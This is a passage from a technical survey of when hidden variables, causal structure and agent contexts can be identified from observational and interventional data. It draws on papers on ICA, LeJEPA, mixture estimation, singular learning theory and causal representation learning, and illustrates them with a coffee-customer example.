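For any rotation matrix $R$, we can define a new context $\tilde z=Rz$ and a new function $\tilde g(\tilde z)=g(R^{-1}\tilde z)$. Since $\tilde g(\tilde z)=g(z)=x$, the new model produces exactly the same records. The new context also consists of independent standard Gaussian variables, because the joint density of such variables depends only on distance from the origin, which a rotation preserves. We therefore can't distinguish $z$ from $\tilde z$, however much data on $x$ we have. After a rotation by 45 degrees, for example, each new variable is an equal blend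 of hurry and tiredness, so changing one new variable changes both hurry and tiredness.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to explain why a standard deep latent-variable model can fit the data perfectly and still have meaningless latent variables. The argument extends to other continuous distributions, because one can stretch each variable until it is Gaussian, rotate, and undo the stretching. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent sources cannot, in general, be recovered after an unknown nonlinear mixing. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a version for disentanglement. It shows that any two or more independent latent variables with a density can be re-mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new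 variable depend on every old one but leave the distribution unchanged.

The theorem applies to arbitrary models, but real data might have structure that a training method happens to exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images with known true factors. The random seed and the tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but they found no reliable way to identify those models without the true labels. The data were static images, so the result doesn't rule out methods that use time or other side information.

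### Side information

Khemakhem and colleagues restore identifiability by adding a second observed variable $u$, such as a class label or the time, that shifts the distribution of the latent variables. They assume that the latent variables are independent once $u$ is fixed.

Suppose the customer's hurry varies more on Mondays than on Fridays, while her tiredness always varies by the same amount. A 45-degree rotation would turn hurry and tiredness into their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt 2$. The covariance of these rotated variables is half the difference between the variances of hurry and tiredness, so it can't be zero on both days. The rotation is ruled out because the rotated variables violate the assumption of independence on at least one of the days.

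The general argument compares the distribution of records under different values of $u$. In the simplest case, without noise, the log-density of each latent variable depends on $u$ through a term $\lambda_i(u)\,T_i(z_i)$. Subtracting the log-density of a record under a reference value $u_0$ cancels everything that involves the unknown function $g$:

$$\log p(x\mid u)-\log p(x\mid u_0)=\sum_i\big(\lambda_i(u)-\lambda_i(u_0)\big)\,T_i(z_i)+\text{const}$$

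Two models that fit the data equally well must have the same left side for every $u$. If $u$ takes enough values and changes the latent variables in sufficiently different ways, the resulting linear equations imply that the $T_i$ of one model are a linear function of those of the other. Often this function must be a reordering, so each latent variable is recovered separately, up to a change of scale. The exception is when $u$ changes only the averages. If Mondays made the customer more hurried on average but no more variable, the rotated variables would still be independent and the ambiguity would remain.

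In practice these conditions are hard to meet. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists what the theory requires of Khemakhem and colleagues' method: an infinitely flexible model, infinite data, an approximation rich enough to contain the true distribution of the latent variables given the data, and an optimiser that finds the globally best fit. An observer also has to find a suitable $u$. The day of the week, for example, would be useless if it had no effect on the customer.

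### Linear recovery from pairs of observations

If the context changes gradually, time alone can supply the extra information. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves this for LeJEPA, a method of training neural networks without labels. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar vectors to pairs of related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video. An encoder could do this trivially by giving every observation the same vector, so a second term in the loss pushes the vectors towards a standard Gaussian distribution.

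The theorem assumes $N$ independent standard Gaussian latent variables that all change at the same rate between the two observations:

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between each latent variable's old and new values. Let $h(z)$ be the vector that the encoder produces when the latent state is $z$. If $h(z)$ is exactly standard Gaussian, then

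$$\mathbb E\,\|h(z')-h(z)\|^2\ \ge\ 2(1-\rho)N$$

with equality only if $h(z)=Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

The proof splits each entry of $h$ into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, using a standard family of polynomials for Gaussian variables. The part of degree $d$ has correlation $\rho^d$ between the two observations. If $\rho=0.9$, the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and about 0.73 for the cubic. Any nonlinear part therefore makes the paired vectors less alike, so the best encoder is linear. The Gaussian requirement then forces this linear map to be a rotation or reflection.

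So LeJEPA undoes an arbitrary nonlinear $g$ but not the rotation from the start of the argument. The rotation doesn't matter for a planner that only needs distances between states, but it is a problem for an observer who wants to measure hurry and tiredness separately. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover each latent variable individually, up to relabelling and sign.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that in worlds with independent latent variables, a distribution that stays the same over time, and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which the best encoder must be linear. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) widens the class of worlds by allowing latent variables on curved surfaces. Its result requires the coordinates of the latent state to be the slowest-changing features of the process, with no other feature equally slow. A pedestrian's heading, drifting at random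 around a circle, would satisfy this.

In simulations that met the assumptions, Klindt and colleagues recovered up to 2,048 latent variables almost perfectly ($R^2>0.999$). The guarantee also weakens only gradually as the loss rises above its minimum. If the excess loss is $\delta$ and the vectors have exactly the right covariance, the squared recovery error is at most $D+D^2$, where $D=\delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$. With $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, that is about 0.06, on a scale where each latent variable has a variance of 1. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed to make $\delta$ small.

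The experiment most relevant to observing an agent used images of a simulated two-joint arm. When Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, the encoder reached an $R^2$ of 0.95. When they used recordings of an agent moving the arm towards goals, the overall $R^2$ never rose above 0.5. The recordings violated several assumptions at once, so it isn't clear which violation lowered the $R^2$. Observers of behaviour usually have data only from agents with goals, which tend to stay in a small part of their space and move through it in a patterned way.

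### Identifiable but expensive

Even when unlimited data would determine the structure, finding it can take an impractical amount of computing or data. *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* (Mossel and Roch, 2006) shows that learning hidden Markov models in general is at least as hard as the problem of learning parity with noise.

In that problem, someone secretly chooses a subset of $n$ positions. The learner sees random strings of $n$ bits, each with a label for whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even. A fixed fraction of the labels are wrong. The problem extends the exclusive-or example to many variables, and leaving out a single relevant bit still makes the label look random. A hidden Markov model with four states can generate such data one bit at a time by keeping a running parity, with transition probabilities that depend on the position.

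A number of examples roughly proportional to $n$ is enough to identify the right subset among the $2^n$ possible ones, but finding it may take too much computation. With 50 positions, trying every subset would mean checking about $10^{15}$ of them, and computer scientists conjecture that no efficient algorithm exists.

In the hard cases, the transition matrices are singular, meaning their determinant is zero, but they still preserve some information about the previous state. Mossel and Roch give an algorithm that needs only polynomial time and data when the determinants are not too close to zero and no state is too rare. It extends the eigenvector calculation above, which they credit to Chang, to finite samples. In the coffee example with persistent days, the determinant is $0.9\times0.75-0.1\times0.25=0.65$, so the customer is an easy case.

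For a learner that has to act, data itself can be the obstacle. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, study this in Hallak and colleagues' setting. With $M$ possible contexts, $S$ states and $A$ actions, they construct cases in which finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best takes a number of episodes of at least the order of

$$\frac{(SA/M)^M}{\epsilon^2}$$

With 15 states and 3 actions, the numerator of that fraction is about 500 for two contexts and about 450,000 for seven. The construction resembles a combination lock: one particular sequence of $M$ actions earns a reward in one particular context, and every wrong sequence earns no reward and gives no information.

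This is a worst case, and Kwon and colleagues identify conditions that avoid it. If the learner finds out the context at the end of each episode, the amount of data needed is polynomial in all the quantities, with no further assumptions. It is also polynomial if the contexts differ enough in every state and under every action, the episodes are long enough, and the learner starts with a good estimate of each process. The starting estimate also mattered in experiments on random problems with seven contexts. Expectation-maximisation got stuck at a poor policy when it started from a poor estimate, but with a good one it did as well as a learner that was told the context after each episode.

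The lower bound doesn't carry over directly to someone watching an agent that already knows the combination, because the observer sees the rewarded sequence without searching for it. But the observer still has to sort the episodes by context, which also becomes difficult when contexts are similar.

### Similar types and too many types

Suppose the customer's probabilities on her two types of day were half as far apart, at about 0.73 and 0.48, with the same shares and the same overall 66 per cent. A rival model with equally common types would again match the first two frequencies, but the gap in the third would be one-eighth as large. Telling the two models apart would take about 26,000 days, or 70 years, instead of 390 days.

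An observer who assumes too many types faces this problem even if the customer has only one, because the surplus types can be arbitrarily close together. *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation* (Heinrich and Kahn, 2015) gives two mixtures that show the difficulty. The first has two equally common types at $-2h$ and $2h$. The second has four-fifths of its weight at $-h$ and one-fifth at $4h$. Both have mean zero and mean square $4h^2$, but the mean cube is 0 for the first and $12h^3$ for the second. With $n$ observations, sampling noise is of order $n^{-1/2}$, so a test can't reliably tell the mixtures apart when $h$ is about $n^{-1/6}$ or smaller.

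Heinrich and Kahn prove that if the truth has $m_0$ types and the model allows $m$, the error in the estimated types shrinks at best as

$$n^{-1/(4(m-m_0)+2)}$$

under certain smoothness and identifiability conditions. The error here is the distance one would have to move the estimated types, weighted by their shares, to turn them into the true ones. With the right number of types the rate is the usual $n^{-1/2}$, and halving the error takes 4 times as much data. With one type too many it takes 64 times as much, and with two too many, 1,024 times. These rates correct an earlier result by Chen, who had found $n^{-1/4}$ regardless of the number of types.

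They describe the worst case among mixtures close to the true one. For any fixed mixture, Heinrich and Kahn show that some estimators eventually reach the faster rate of $n^{-1/2}$. But the amount of data needed to reach that rate depends on the unknown mixture, so the result is of little use to someone with a finite record.

Estimates of the types can converge even more slowly when each type has more than one unknown feature. For Gaussian mixtures in which each type has its own mean and variance, *Identifiability and optimal rates of convergence for parameters of multiple types* (2015) gives a rate of $n^{-1/8}$ with one surplus type and $n^{-1/12}$ with two. The overall fitted distribution of the data still approaches the true one at about $n^{-1/2}$.

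### Why a bound on prediction error is not a bound on structural error

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than it did on its training data. In one of the simplest versions, an observer chooses among $K$ models using $n$ independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $f$ on the list satisfies

$$L(f)\le \hat L(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln K+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

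where $\hat L$ is the average loss on the examples and $L$ the expected loss on new ones. Every term is a loss or a count. Two models with the same loss get the same guarantee, however different their hidden structure.

After seeing the first two coffees, the rival customer model and the true one make the same best guess for the third. Both guess A unless the first two coffees came from B, so they are right equally often. When the models are scored on the probabilities they assign, the rival's loss is only about 0.002 bits per purchase higher. Yet in the rival model, half of all days are of the type on which the customer likes A less, while the true figure is 29 per cent.

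Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the same gap can appear in neural networks. They consider networks that turn an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ and give each possible answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)^{\top}g(y))$. Many language models and image classifiers have this form. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then a linear map turns one network's vectors into the other's. But for any tolerance, however small, there are two networks whose probabilities agree to within it but whose vectors no linear map can match, even approximately.

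To construct the pair, Nielsen and colleagues take a network whose inputs form clusters, one for each answer, and rearrange the clusters along with the matching answer vectors $g(y)$, so that each input still points most closely to its own answer. They then lengthen the answer vectors until both networks assign almost all the probability to each input's own answer. The arrangement of the clusters affects only how the tiny remainder is divided among the wrong answers, so the two networks' predictions are very close by the usual measure of distance. They found the same effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where some networks that performed similarly well had substantially different representations.

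Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance, based on differences in log-probability, and prove that models close by this distance have similar representations. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. So large networks may often learn similar representations in practice, but a low loss doesn't guarantee it.

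Inferring structure from prediction requires a separate inequality that bounds the structural error in terms of the excess loss. LeJEPA's error bound is one example, since it bounds the error in the latent variables in terms of the gap in the training loss. Heinrich and Kahn's upper bounds also use such an inequality, in which a small difference between two distributions permits a much larger difference between their types. All of these inequalities depend on assumptions about how the data were produced, which the observer usually can't check from the loss alone.

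### When prediction is cheap

Prediction can even become easier where the parameters are unidentifiable. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory makes this precise for Bayesian prediction, which averages over all parameter values in proportion to their probability given the data. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) states the main result: for large $n$, the expected excess loss on new data, measured in nats (units of about 1.44 bits), is approximately

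$$\frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a positive rational number called the learning coefficient, or real log canonical threshold. In a regular model, where the data determine every parameter and the loss rises like a bowl around the true values, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. In a singular model $\lambda$ can be smaller, but under standard conditions it is never larger.

Roughly, $\lambda$ measures how much of the parameter space predicts almost perfectly. The volume of parameter settings with excess loss below $\epsilon$ shrinks like $\epsilon^\lambda$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the loss is shaped like a $d$-dimensional bowl, each parameter has to be within about $\sqrt\epsilon$ of its true value, so the volume is about $\epsilon^{d/2}$ and $\lambda = d/2$. If the loss is flat in some directions, more settings predict well and $\lambda$ is lower.

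Suppose someone fits the two-type model to a customer who has only one type of day and buys at A with probability $q_0$. The model is exactly right whenever $q_A=q_B=q_0$, whatever $w$ is. Near that line, the excess loss grows roughly as $s^2+t^4$, where $s$ is the error in the overall share of purchases at A and $t$ is the gap between $q_A$ and $q_B$. Keeping the excess loss below $\epsilon$ requires $s$ to be within about $\epsilon^{1/2}$ of zero and $t$ within about $\epsilon^{1/4}$, while $w$ can take any value. The set of parameters that meet this requirement therefore has volume about $\epsilon^{3/4}$.

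| Customer and record | Parameters in the model | $\lambda$ | Does unlimited data fix the share of A-days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, three coffees a day | 3 | 3/2 | Yes |
| Two types, two coffees a day | 3 | 1 | No |
| One type, three coffees a day | 3 | 3/4 | No |

For the customer with a single type, a one-parameter model would have $\lambda=1/2$, so the two unnecessary parameters add only $1/(4n)$ to the expected loss. The estimates of the types themselves converge slowly in this same situation. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, the parameter estimates also converged slowly when the contexts were hard to separate, but the policy kept improving steadily. They conjecture that a good policy requires an accurate distribution of outcomes but not accurate parameters.

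Working out $\lambda$ is difficult for most models. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, gives a formula that covers many cases and uses it to bound $\lambda$ for mixtures of binomial distributions, which include the coffee model. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the theory describes only the limit of large samples, and develops a version for finite ones. The theory also applies to Bayesian averaging, whereas engineers usually train a neural network to a single setting of its parameters.

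The figure $\lambda/n$ also assumes that new days resemble the old ones. The rival model with equally common types predicts two coffees a day as well as the true model, as long as the mix of days stays the same. If every day became a B-day, whether by chance or because someone forced it, the customer would buy at A 30 per cent of the time, but the rival would predict 43 per cent.

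## What do interventions add to observation?

If someone can force a B-day, two coffees a day are enough to recover the customer's types of day after all. On forced B-days she buys at A 30 per cent of the time, which gives $q_B$ directly. Putting that number into the two equations from the ordinary record leaves

$$w(q_A-0.3)\approx 0.357,\qquad w(q_A^2-0.09)\approx 0.393$$

Dividing the right-hand equation by the left gives $q_A+0.3=1.1$, so $q_A$ is 0.8 and $w$ is 0.71. The experiment also takes less time than observation alone. It needs about 25 forced B-days to separate the true model from the rival with equally common types by two standard errors, whereas without intervening, an observer needs a third coffee and about 390 days.

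Forcing a B-day may be difficult, though. If B-days happen because the machine at A breaks down, unplugging it will produce one. But if they happen because a colleague sends her on an errand, unplugging the machine produces a new kind of day, and we can't infer $q_B$ from what she buys that day.

### Three places to intervene

An experimenter can change the customer's environment, change the information that reaches her, or choose her actions for her. In a structural causal model, each of these replaces a different equation.

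Unplugging the machine changes the environment, but it affects her choice of café only once she knows about it, so her response also depends on how she finds out. Hanging an "out of order" sign on a working machine changes her belief but not the machine. If the sign makes her avoid A as much as a real breakdown does, then breakdowns probably affect her through her beliefs, although neither experiment separates what she believes from what she wants.

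Walking her to B sets her action for her, so it no longer depends on the context. Her purchase then gives no information about the type of day, but it does show what buying at B leads to. In the earlier physician example, assigning treatments at random would show that treatment 0 works better. So interventions on the environment or on information mostly help an observer learn the agent's policy, while interventions on actions help the observer learn how the world responds to the agent.

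### Changing one mechanism at a time

An intervention alters one mechanism and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so any difference between the ordinary data and the experimental data must come from that mechanism. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example with two variables, which also fits the coffee customer.

Let $t$ be her tiredness and $h$ her hurry, both hidden and both measured from their averages. Being tired makes her hurry less. The observer records the minutes she sits in the café, $m$, and her walking speed, $s$, also measured from their averages:

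$$t=e_2,\qquad h=-t+e_1,\qquad m=-2h+2t,\qquad s=2h-t$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. A rival model says that hurry and tiredness are unrelated, and that tiredness has a stronger direct effect on both measurements:

$$t=e_2,\qquad h=e_1,\qquad m=-2h+4t,\qquad s=2h-3t$$

Substituting for $h$ and $t$ gives $m=-2e_1+4e_2$ and $s=2e_1-3e_2$ in both models, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. If an experimenter evens out her sleep, which cuts the variance of her tiredness to a quarter, both models still predict the same data. But if the experimenter instead gives her random deadlines, so that her hurry has a variance of 1 and no longer depends on how tired she is, the models predict different data.

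| Condition | Model | Variance of $m$ | Variance of $s$ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | Both | 20 | 13 | −16 |
| Even sleep | Both | 8 | 6.25 | −7 |
| Random deadlines | True | 8 | 5 | −6 |
| Random deadlines | Rival | 20 | 13 | −16 |

Adjusting the spread of the deadlines would not make the rival model match the true one, because under random deadlines the variance of $m$ exceeds that of $s$ by 3 in the true model and by 7 in the rival, whatever the spread.

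With both experiments, the observer can work out the whole model. Every entry of the inverse covariance matrix changes by 3 between ordinary days and days after even sleep. This change weights $m$ and $s$ equally, so tiredness is proportional to $m+s$. Under random deadlines, hurry must be uncorrelated with tiredness, and the only such combination of the measurements, up to scale, is $\tfrac12 m+s$. The observer then regresses $\tfrac12 m+s$ on $m+s$ using data from ordinary days and finds a slope of −1, which is the effect of tiredness on hurry.

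The observer doesn't need to know which experiment changed which variable. Squires and colleagues prove that the change in the inverse covariance matrix has rank one if the altered variable has no hidden causes, and rank two otherwise. The change has rank one in the even-sleep experiment and rank two in the deadline experiment, so hurry must have a hidden cause.

### One experiment per hidden variable

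Squires and colleagues extend this to $d$ hidden variables. They assume that the hidden variables affect one another linearly, without cycles, and that a linear mixing function turns them into at least $d$ measurements without losing information. Each experiment alters a single hidden variable, and the mixing function is the same in every experiment. Observational data plus one perfect intervention on each hidden variable then determine the causal graph, the strengths of the effects and the mixing function, except for the names and scales of the hidden variables. In the worst case, this is impossible if even one hidden variable has no intervention.

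A perfect intervention removes a variable's dependence on its causes but lets it keep varying at random, as the deadlines did. A soft intervention only changes that dependence. If a tired customer still hurried a little less under a deadline, hurry and tiredness would remain correlated, and the step that found $\tfrac12 m+s$ would give the wrong answer. With soft interventions, Squires and colleagues can recover only which variables affect which others, directly or indirectly. If bad sleep causes tiredness and tiredness reduces hurry, the observer could learn that sleep affects hurry, but not whether any of that effect is direct.

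The theorem assumes at least as many measurements as hidden variables. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) removes this restriction and still needs only one perfect intervention per hidden variable. But when hidden variables outnumber measurements, covariances don't contain enough information, so the observer must use finer features of the data, such as skewness. These help only if the randomness is not Gaussian.

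### Nonlinear records and unknown targets

Behaviour rarely depends linearly on the context. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) allows the mixing function to be a polynomial, but requires a stricter kind of experiment that holds one hidden variable at a fixed value. The method trains a network to reconstruct the records, then uses the data from each experiment to find a linear combination of the network's outputs that corresponds to the fixed variable. For example, if the experimenter fixes hurry, a combination that stops varying is a good candidate for hurry.

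*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows almost any smooth mixing function that never gives two different contexts the same record. The hidden variables must still be Gaussian and affect one another linearly. One perfect intervention on each variable is again enough to recover everything except the variables' names and scales, and the observer doesn't need to know which variable each experiment altered. If the interventions are soft, the observer again learns only which variables are upstream of which.

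As in Khemakhem and colleagues' argument, the proof compares the log-densities of a record $x$ under two conditions, which cancels the unknown mixing function. In the even-sleep experiment, what remains is

$$\log p_{\text{even sleep}}(x)-\log p_{\text{ordinary}}(x)=\ln 2-1.5\,t^2$$

So the comparison shows how far from average the customer's tiredness was when each record was made, even if $m$ and $s$ were complicated functions of hurry and tiredness. Buchholz and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that trains a network to tell experimental records from ordinary ones.

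*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) also drops the Gaussian and linear assumptions, but it requires two different perfect interventions on each hidden variable. The observer must know that both experiments in a pair altered the same variable, but not which variable it was. This requirement is stronger than it sounds, because Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that knowing which single-variable interventions share a target amounts to knowing the targets, up to the variables' names.

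Ng and colleagues try to do without all of these simplifications, allowing soft interventions, interventions on several variables at once and unknown targets. They still recover the full causal graph when each hidden variable is a smooth function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, but they need many environments that differ in sufficiently varied ways. Their assumptions require at least eight environments for two hidden variables joined by an arrow, compared with three in the linear example. They also recover some variables only mixed with others. In the coffee example, they would recover tiredness on its own, but hurry only as an unknown function of hurry and tiredness.

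None of these theorems covers the original customer with her two types of day. They assume that the record determines the context, apart from measurement noise that one can remove beforehand, but a day with two coffees from A and one from B could be of either type. An observer would need a much richer record of each day for the theorems to apply.

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Concept Modulation Models* that differences of log-densities underlie many of these results. They use these differences to ask when two models that agree on every condition tried so far must also agree on a new one. Suppose a sign at A and a free pastry at B each change the log-density of the customer's context, and the two changes add when the experimenter uses both. If two models both have this additive property, and agree on ordinary days, on days with only the sign and on days with only the pastry, they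 must also agree on days with both. If the sign and the pastry interact, the models may disagree about days with both.

### Changing several variables at once

With $d$ variables, intervening on each one separately takes $d$ experiments. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that roughly $\log d$ environments are enough if each environment alters several variables.

Each variable can be fixed or free in each of three environments, which gives $2^3=8$ possible patterns. Eight variables could therefore each have a different pattern, which might let an observer tell them apart. Intervening on one variable at a time would take eight experiments for the same eight variables.

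The proof requires that, for every pair of variables, one environment fixes the first and leaves the second free, and another does the reverse. Distinct patterns alone don't guarantee this. Under this condition, three environments are enough for only three variables, and eight variables need five. Large sets of variables still need relatively few environments, since 13 are enough for 1,000 variables.

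Suppose the experimenter fixes each of eight variables in two of the five environments, using a different pair for each variable, and leaves it free in the other three. A fixed variable adds nothing to the variation in the records, so each environment's records vary only in the directions that belong to its free variables. Every variable other than hurry is fixed in at least one of the three environments where hurry is free, so hurry's direction is the only one that all three share. Fixing each variable in a different set of environments would not be enough to guarantee this, because a variable that was free in every environment would also vary in all three.

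The observer doesn't need to know the patterns beforehand, because Lee and colleagues recover them by counting how many directions each combination of environments has in common. Once the observer knows every variable's direction, they can calculate the hidden variables from the records. To find the causal graph, Lee and colleagues compare two datasets without interventions. The variance of each hidden variable's random part differs between the two datasets, and the ratio of the two variances must be different for every variable.

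They also give bounds for finite data, which most of this literature lacks. Let $n$ be the number of records, $p$ the number of measurements in each, and $r$ the largest number of free variables in any environment. When the variances are well behaved, the error in the estimated mixing matrix, divided by $\sqrt d$, is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{r\log(pn)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-1/(pn)$. With the same probability, the method recovers the causal graph exactly if the weakest direct effect is at least of the order of

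$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2\log(pn)}{n}}$$

Apart from the logarithm, the amount of data needed quadruples when the effect to be detected is half as strong, or when the number of hidden variables doubles. The bound on the mixing matrix improves on an earlier bound for single-variable interventions, which shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. At that slower rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four.

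These bounds omit constant factors, so they don't give a specific number of records. They can also require a lot of data when the records vary much more in some directions than in others. In the general version of the graph result, the required effect size grows with the cube of the ratio between the largest and smallest variances. Raising that ratio from 1 to 10 would multiply the amount of data that guarantees success by about a million, although the method may do better than its guarantee. The approach also requires records without measurement noise and variables that stop varying completely when an experimenter fixes them.

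### Intervening on the context itself

So far, the causal graph has been the same in every environment except for the links that an intervention cuts. A context can also determine which links exist. Suppose a colleague sometimes follows the customer to her café. The customer's type of day may affect the colleague's type of day, because she passes on news about the machine. It may also affect whether he follows her, and if he does follow her, his type of day may affect how he responds.

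*Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) proves that in systems like this, if the contexts are hidden, data on the visible variables cannot separate how contexts spread, how they create links, and how they determine each variable's response. The result holds even if experimenters set the visible variables or alter single links. Walking the customer to B would show whether her purchases influence his, but not how her type of day reaches him.

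Interventions on the contexts remove this obstacle. Orujlu and colleagues show that experimenters who can set both the contexts and the visible variables can identify all three processes, for the settings that the experiments reach. But the theorem assumes that the experimenters can measure the contexts and can detect the links by probing the system. The context is then no longer hidden in the sense used here, so the result describes what an adequate experiment would have to include.

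Hidden links cause a separate problem, which Orujlu and colleagues illustrate with two machines, one that computes $x(y+z)$ and one that computes $xy+xz$. Setting $x$, $y$ and $z$ can never distinguish them, but changing the value on only one of the wires that leave $x$ can. If $x=2$ and $y=z=1$, and one wire is changed to carry 3, the first machine gives 6 because it has only one wire from $x$, while the second gives 5 because its other wire still carries 2.

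They found the same pattern in a detailed simulation of the human retina. They blocked 40 per cent of the connections from light-sensing cells to the next layer and strengthened the rest to compensate. When they fixed the voltage of a single light-sensing cell, the altered retina responded much like the original, with an average difference of 0.044 on a standard measure of distance between distributions. When they set the strength of the connections directly, the difference was about three times as large, at 0.131. These figures come from only two simulated patches of retina.

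Orujlu and colleagues' test of the theorem about hidden contexts is less informative. They swapped the names of two cell types along with their parameters, and could not distinguish the resulting activity from the original. This is unsurprising, because the swap does little more than rename the types.

### When the agent's actions hardly vary

An observer may also want to know what would happen if the agent acted differently. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies when records of an agent's behaviour can answer that question. The world model here belongs to the learner, who uses the agent's actions as data about the environment.

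They assume that the hidden state $z_t$ and the action $a_t$ are jointly Gaussian, and that

$$z_{t+1}=Mz_t+Na_t+\xi_t,\qquad x_t=g(z_t)$$

where $\xi_t$ is independent Gaussian noise and $g$ is an unknown function that loses no information. The learner sees $x_t$ and $a_t$. It trains an encoder as in LeJEPA, the method that Klindt and colleagues analysed, and adds a predictor that forecasts the next vector from the current vector and the action.

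Zhang and colleagues prove that perfect training recovers both the hidden state and the effect of every action, up to a rotation or reflection, under two conditions. One concerns the state. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ be the shares of the next state's variance that the current state and action can predict, in the least and most predictable directions. The proof requires

$$\lambda_{\min}>\lambda_{\max}^2$$

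because a nonlinear feature, such as the square of a hidden variable, can have a predictable share of at most $\lambda_{\max}^2$. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.5, every true direction is easier to predict than any nonlinear feature, whose share is at most 0.36. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, the encoder might reduce its loss by replacing the less predictable direction with a nonlinear feature of the other.

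The other condition is that the actions must vary even when the state is the same. Suppose $z$ is the customer's tiredness, $a$ is how much coffee she drinks, and coffee reduces tiredness, so that on average $z_{t+1}=0.9z_t-0.4a_t$. If her drinking always matches her tiredness, so that $a_t=z_t$, the data follow $z_{t+1}=0.5z_t$ on average. A model in which coffee does nothing and tiredness wears off by itself fits them just as well. If someone took away her coffee when $z_t=1$, the true model would predict a tiredness of 0.9, while the other model would predict 0.5.

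A little variation in her habits makes the effect of coffee identifiable, but barely. Let

$$a_t=\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,z_t+\sigma\eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise, so a share $\sigma^2$ of the variance in her coffee drinking has nothing to do with her tiredness. With $\sigma=0.2$ that share is 4 per cent. A model in which coffee does nothing, and tiredness falls to about 0.51 of its previous value, then has a mean squared error of only 0.0064 in its average predictions on her usual behaviour. If an experimenter raises the unrelated variance to 1, the error becomes 0.16, which is 25 times as large.

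Zhang and colleagues prove this in general. For any small error on the agent's usual behaviour, there is a predictor whose error on such counterfactual actions is $1/\sigma^2$ times as large. This factor is 100 at $\sigma=0.1$ and grows without bound as $\sigma$ approaches zero. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it.

Their experiments suggest that training does produce predictors with this kind of fault. The simulated worlds had two-dimensional states and actions, and each used one of four nonlinear functions $g$. For each function, Zhang and colleagues trained five models at each of six values of $\sigma$ from 0 to 1, using 100,000 transitions per model. They then tested all the models on the same counterfactual actions, drawn independently of the state with a standard deviation of 2. At $\sigma=0$, the models predicted the outcomes of the agent's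 usual actions accurately, but they made large errors on the counterfactual actions and could not separate the effect of the state from that of the action. Both problems eased as $\sigma$ increased. The error in the learned states was low at every $\sigma$, so the large errors came from failing to learn what actions do. Because the test actions were more spread out than those in the theorem, the experiments support the trend but don't test the factor of $1/\sigma^2$.

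The errors also affected planning. Zhang and colleagues had each model choose among 210 six-step action sequences to reach each of 180 goals. For every goal, at least one sequence could reach it exactly. Models trained with little variation in the actions often chose sequences that ended far from the goal. With plenty of variation, the average distance from the goal fell almost to zero.

A separate set of runs varied the gap $\lambda_{\min}-\lambda_{\max}^2$ from −0.26 to 0.24. The errors fell steadily as the gap grew, with no jump at zero, so the condition on the state seems sufficient but not necessary.

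These results all come from small, linear, Gaussian worlds. But the problem with actions is likely to be common, because a competent agent with settled habits tends to do the same thing each time it is in the same state. Records of its behaviour may predict its future very well but still contain little information about the alternatives it never tries.

### Experiments on real agents

The theorems mostly assume that an experimenter can alter one hidden variable without disturbing the others, or at least alter a different set each time. Squires and colleagues consider cells exposed to drugs, where each drug would have to disrupt a single mechanism completely. They don't expect all drugs to be so selective, and suggest screening out those that aren't. They also provide a statistical test that can detect some violations of the assumption.

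Selective interventions seem at least as hard with people. An "out of order" sign may change the customer's belief about the machine, but it may also annoy her or make her think A is badly run. She may only half believe the sign, which would make it a soft intervention. Soft interventions are common in biology too, as Ng and colleagues point out, because many methods raise or lower a gene's activity without cutting it off from its usual causes.

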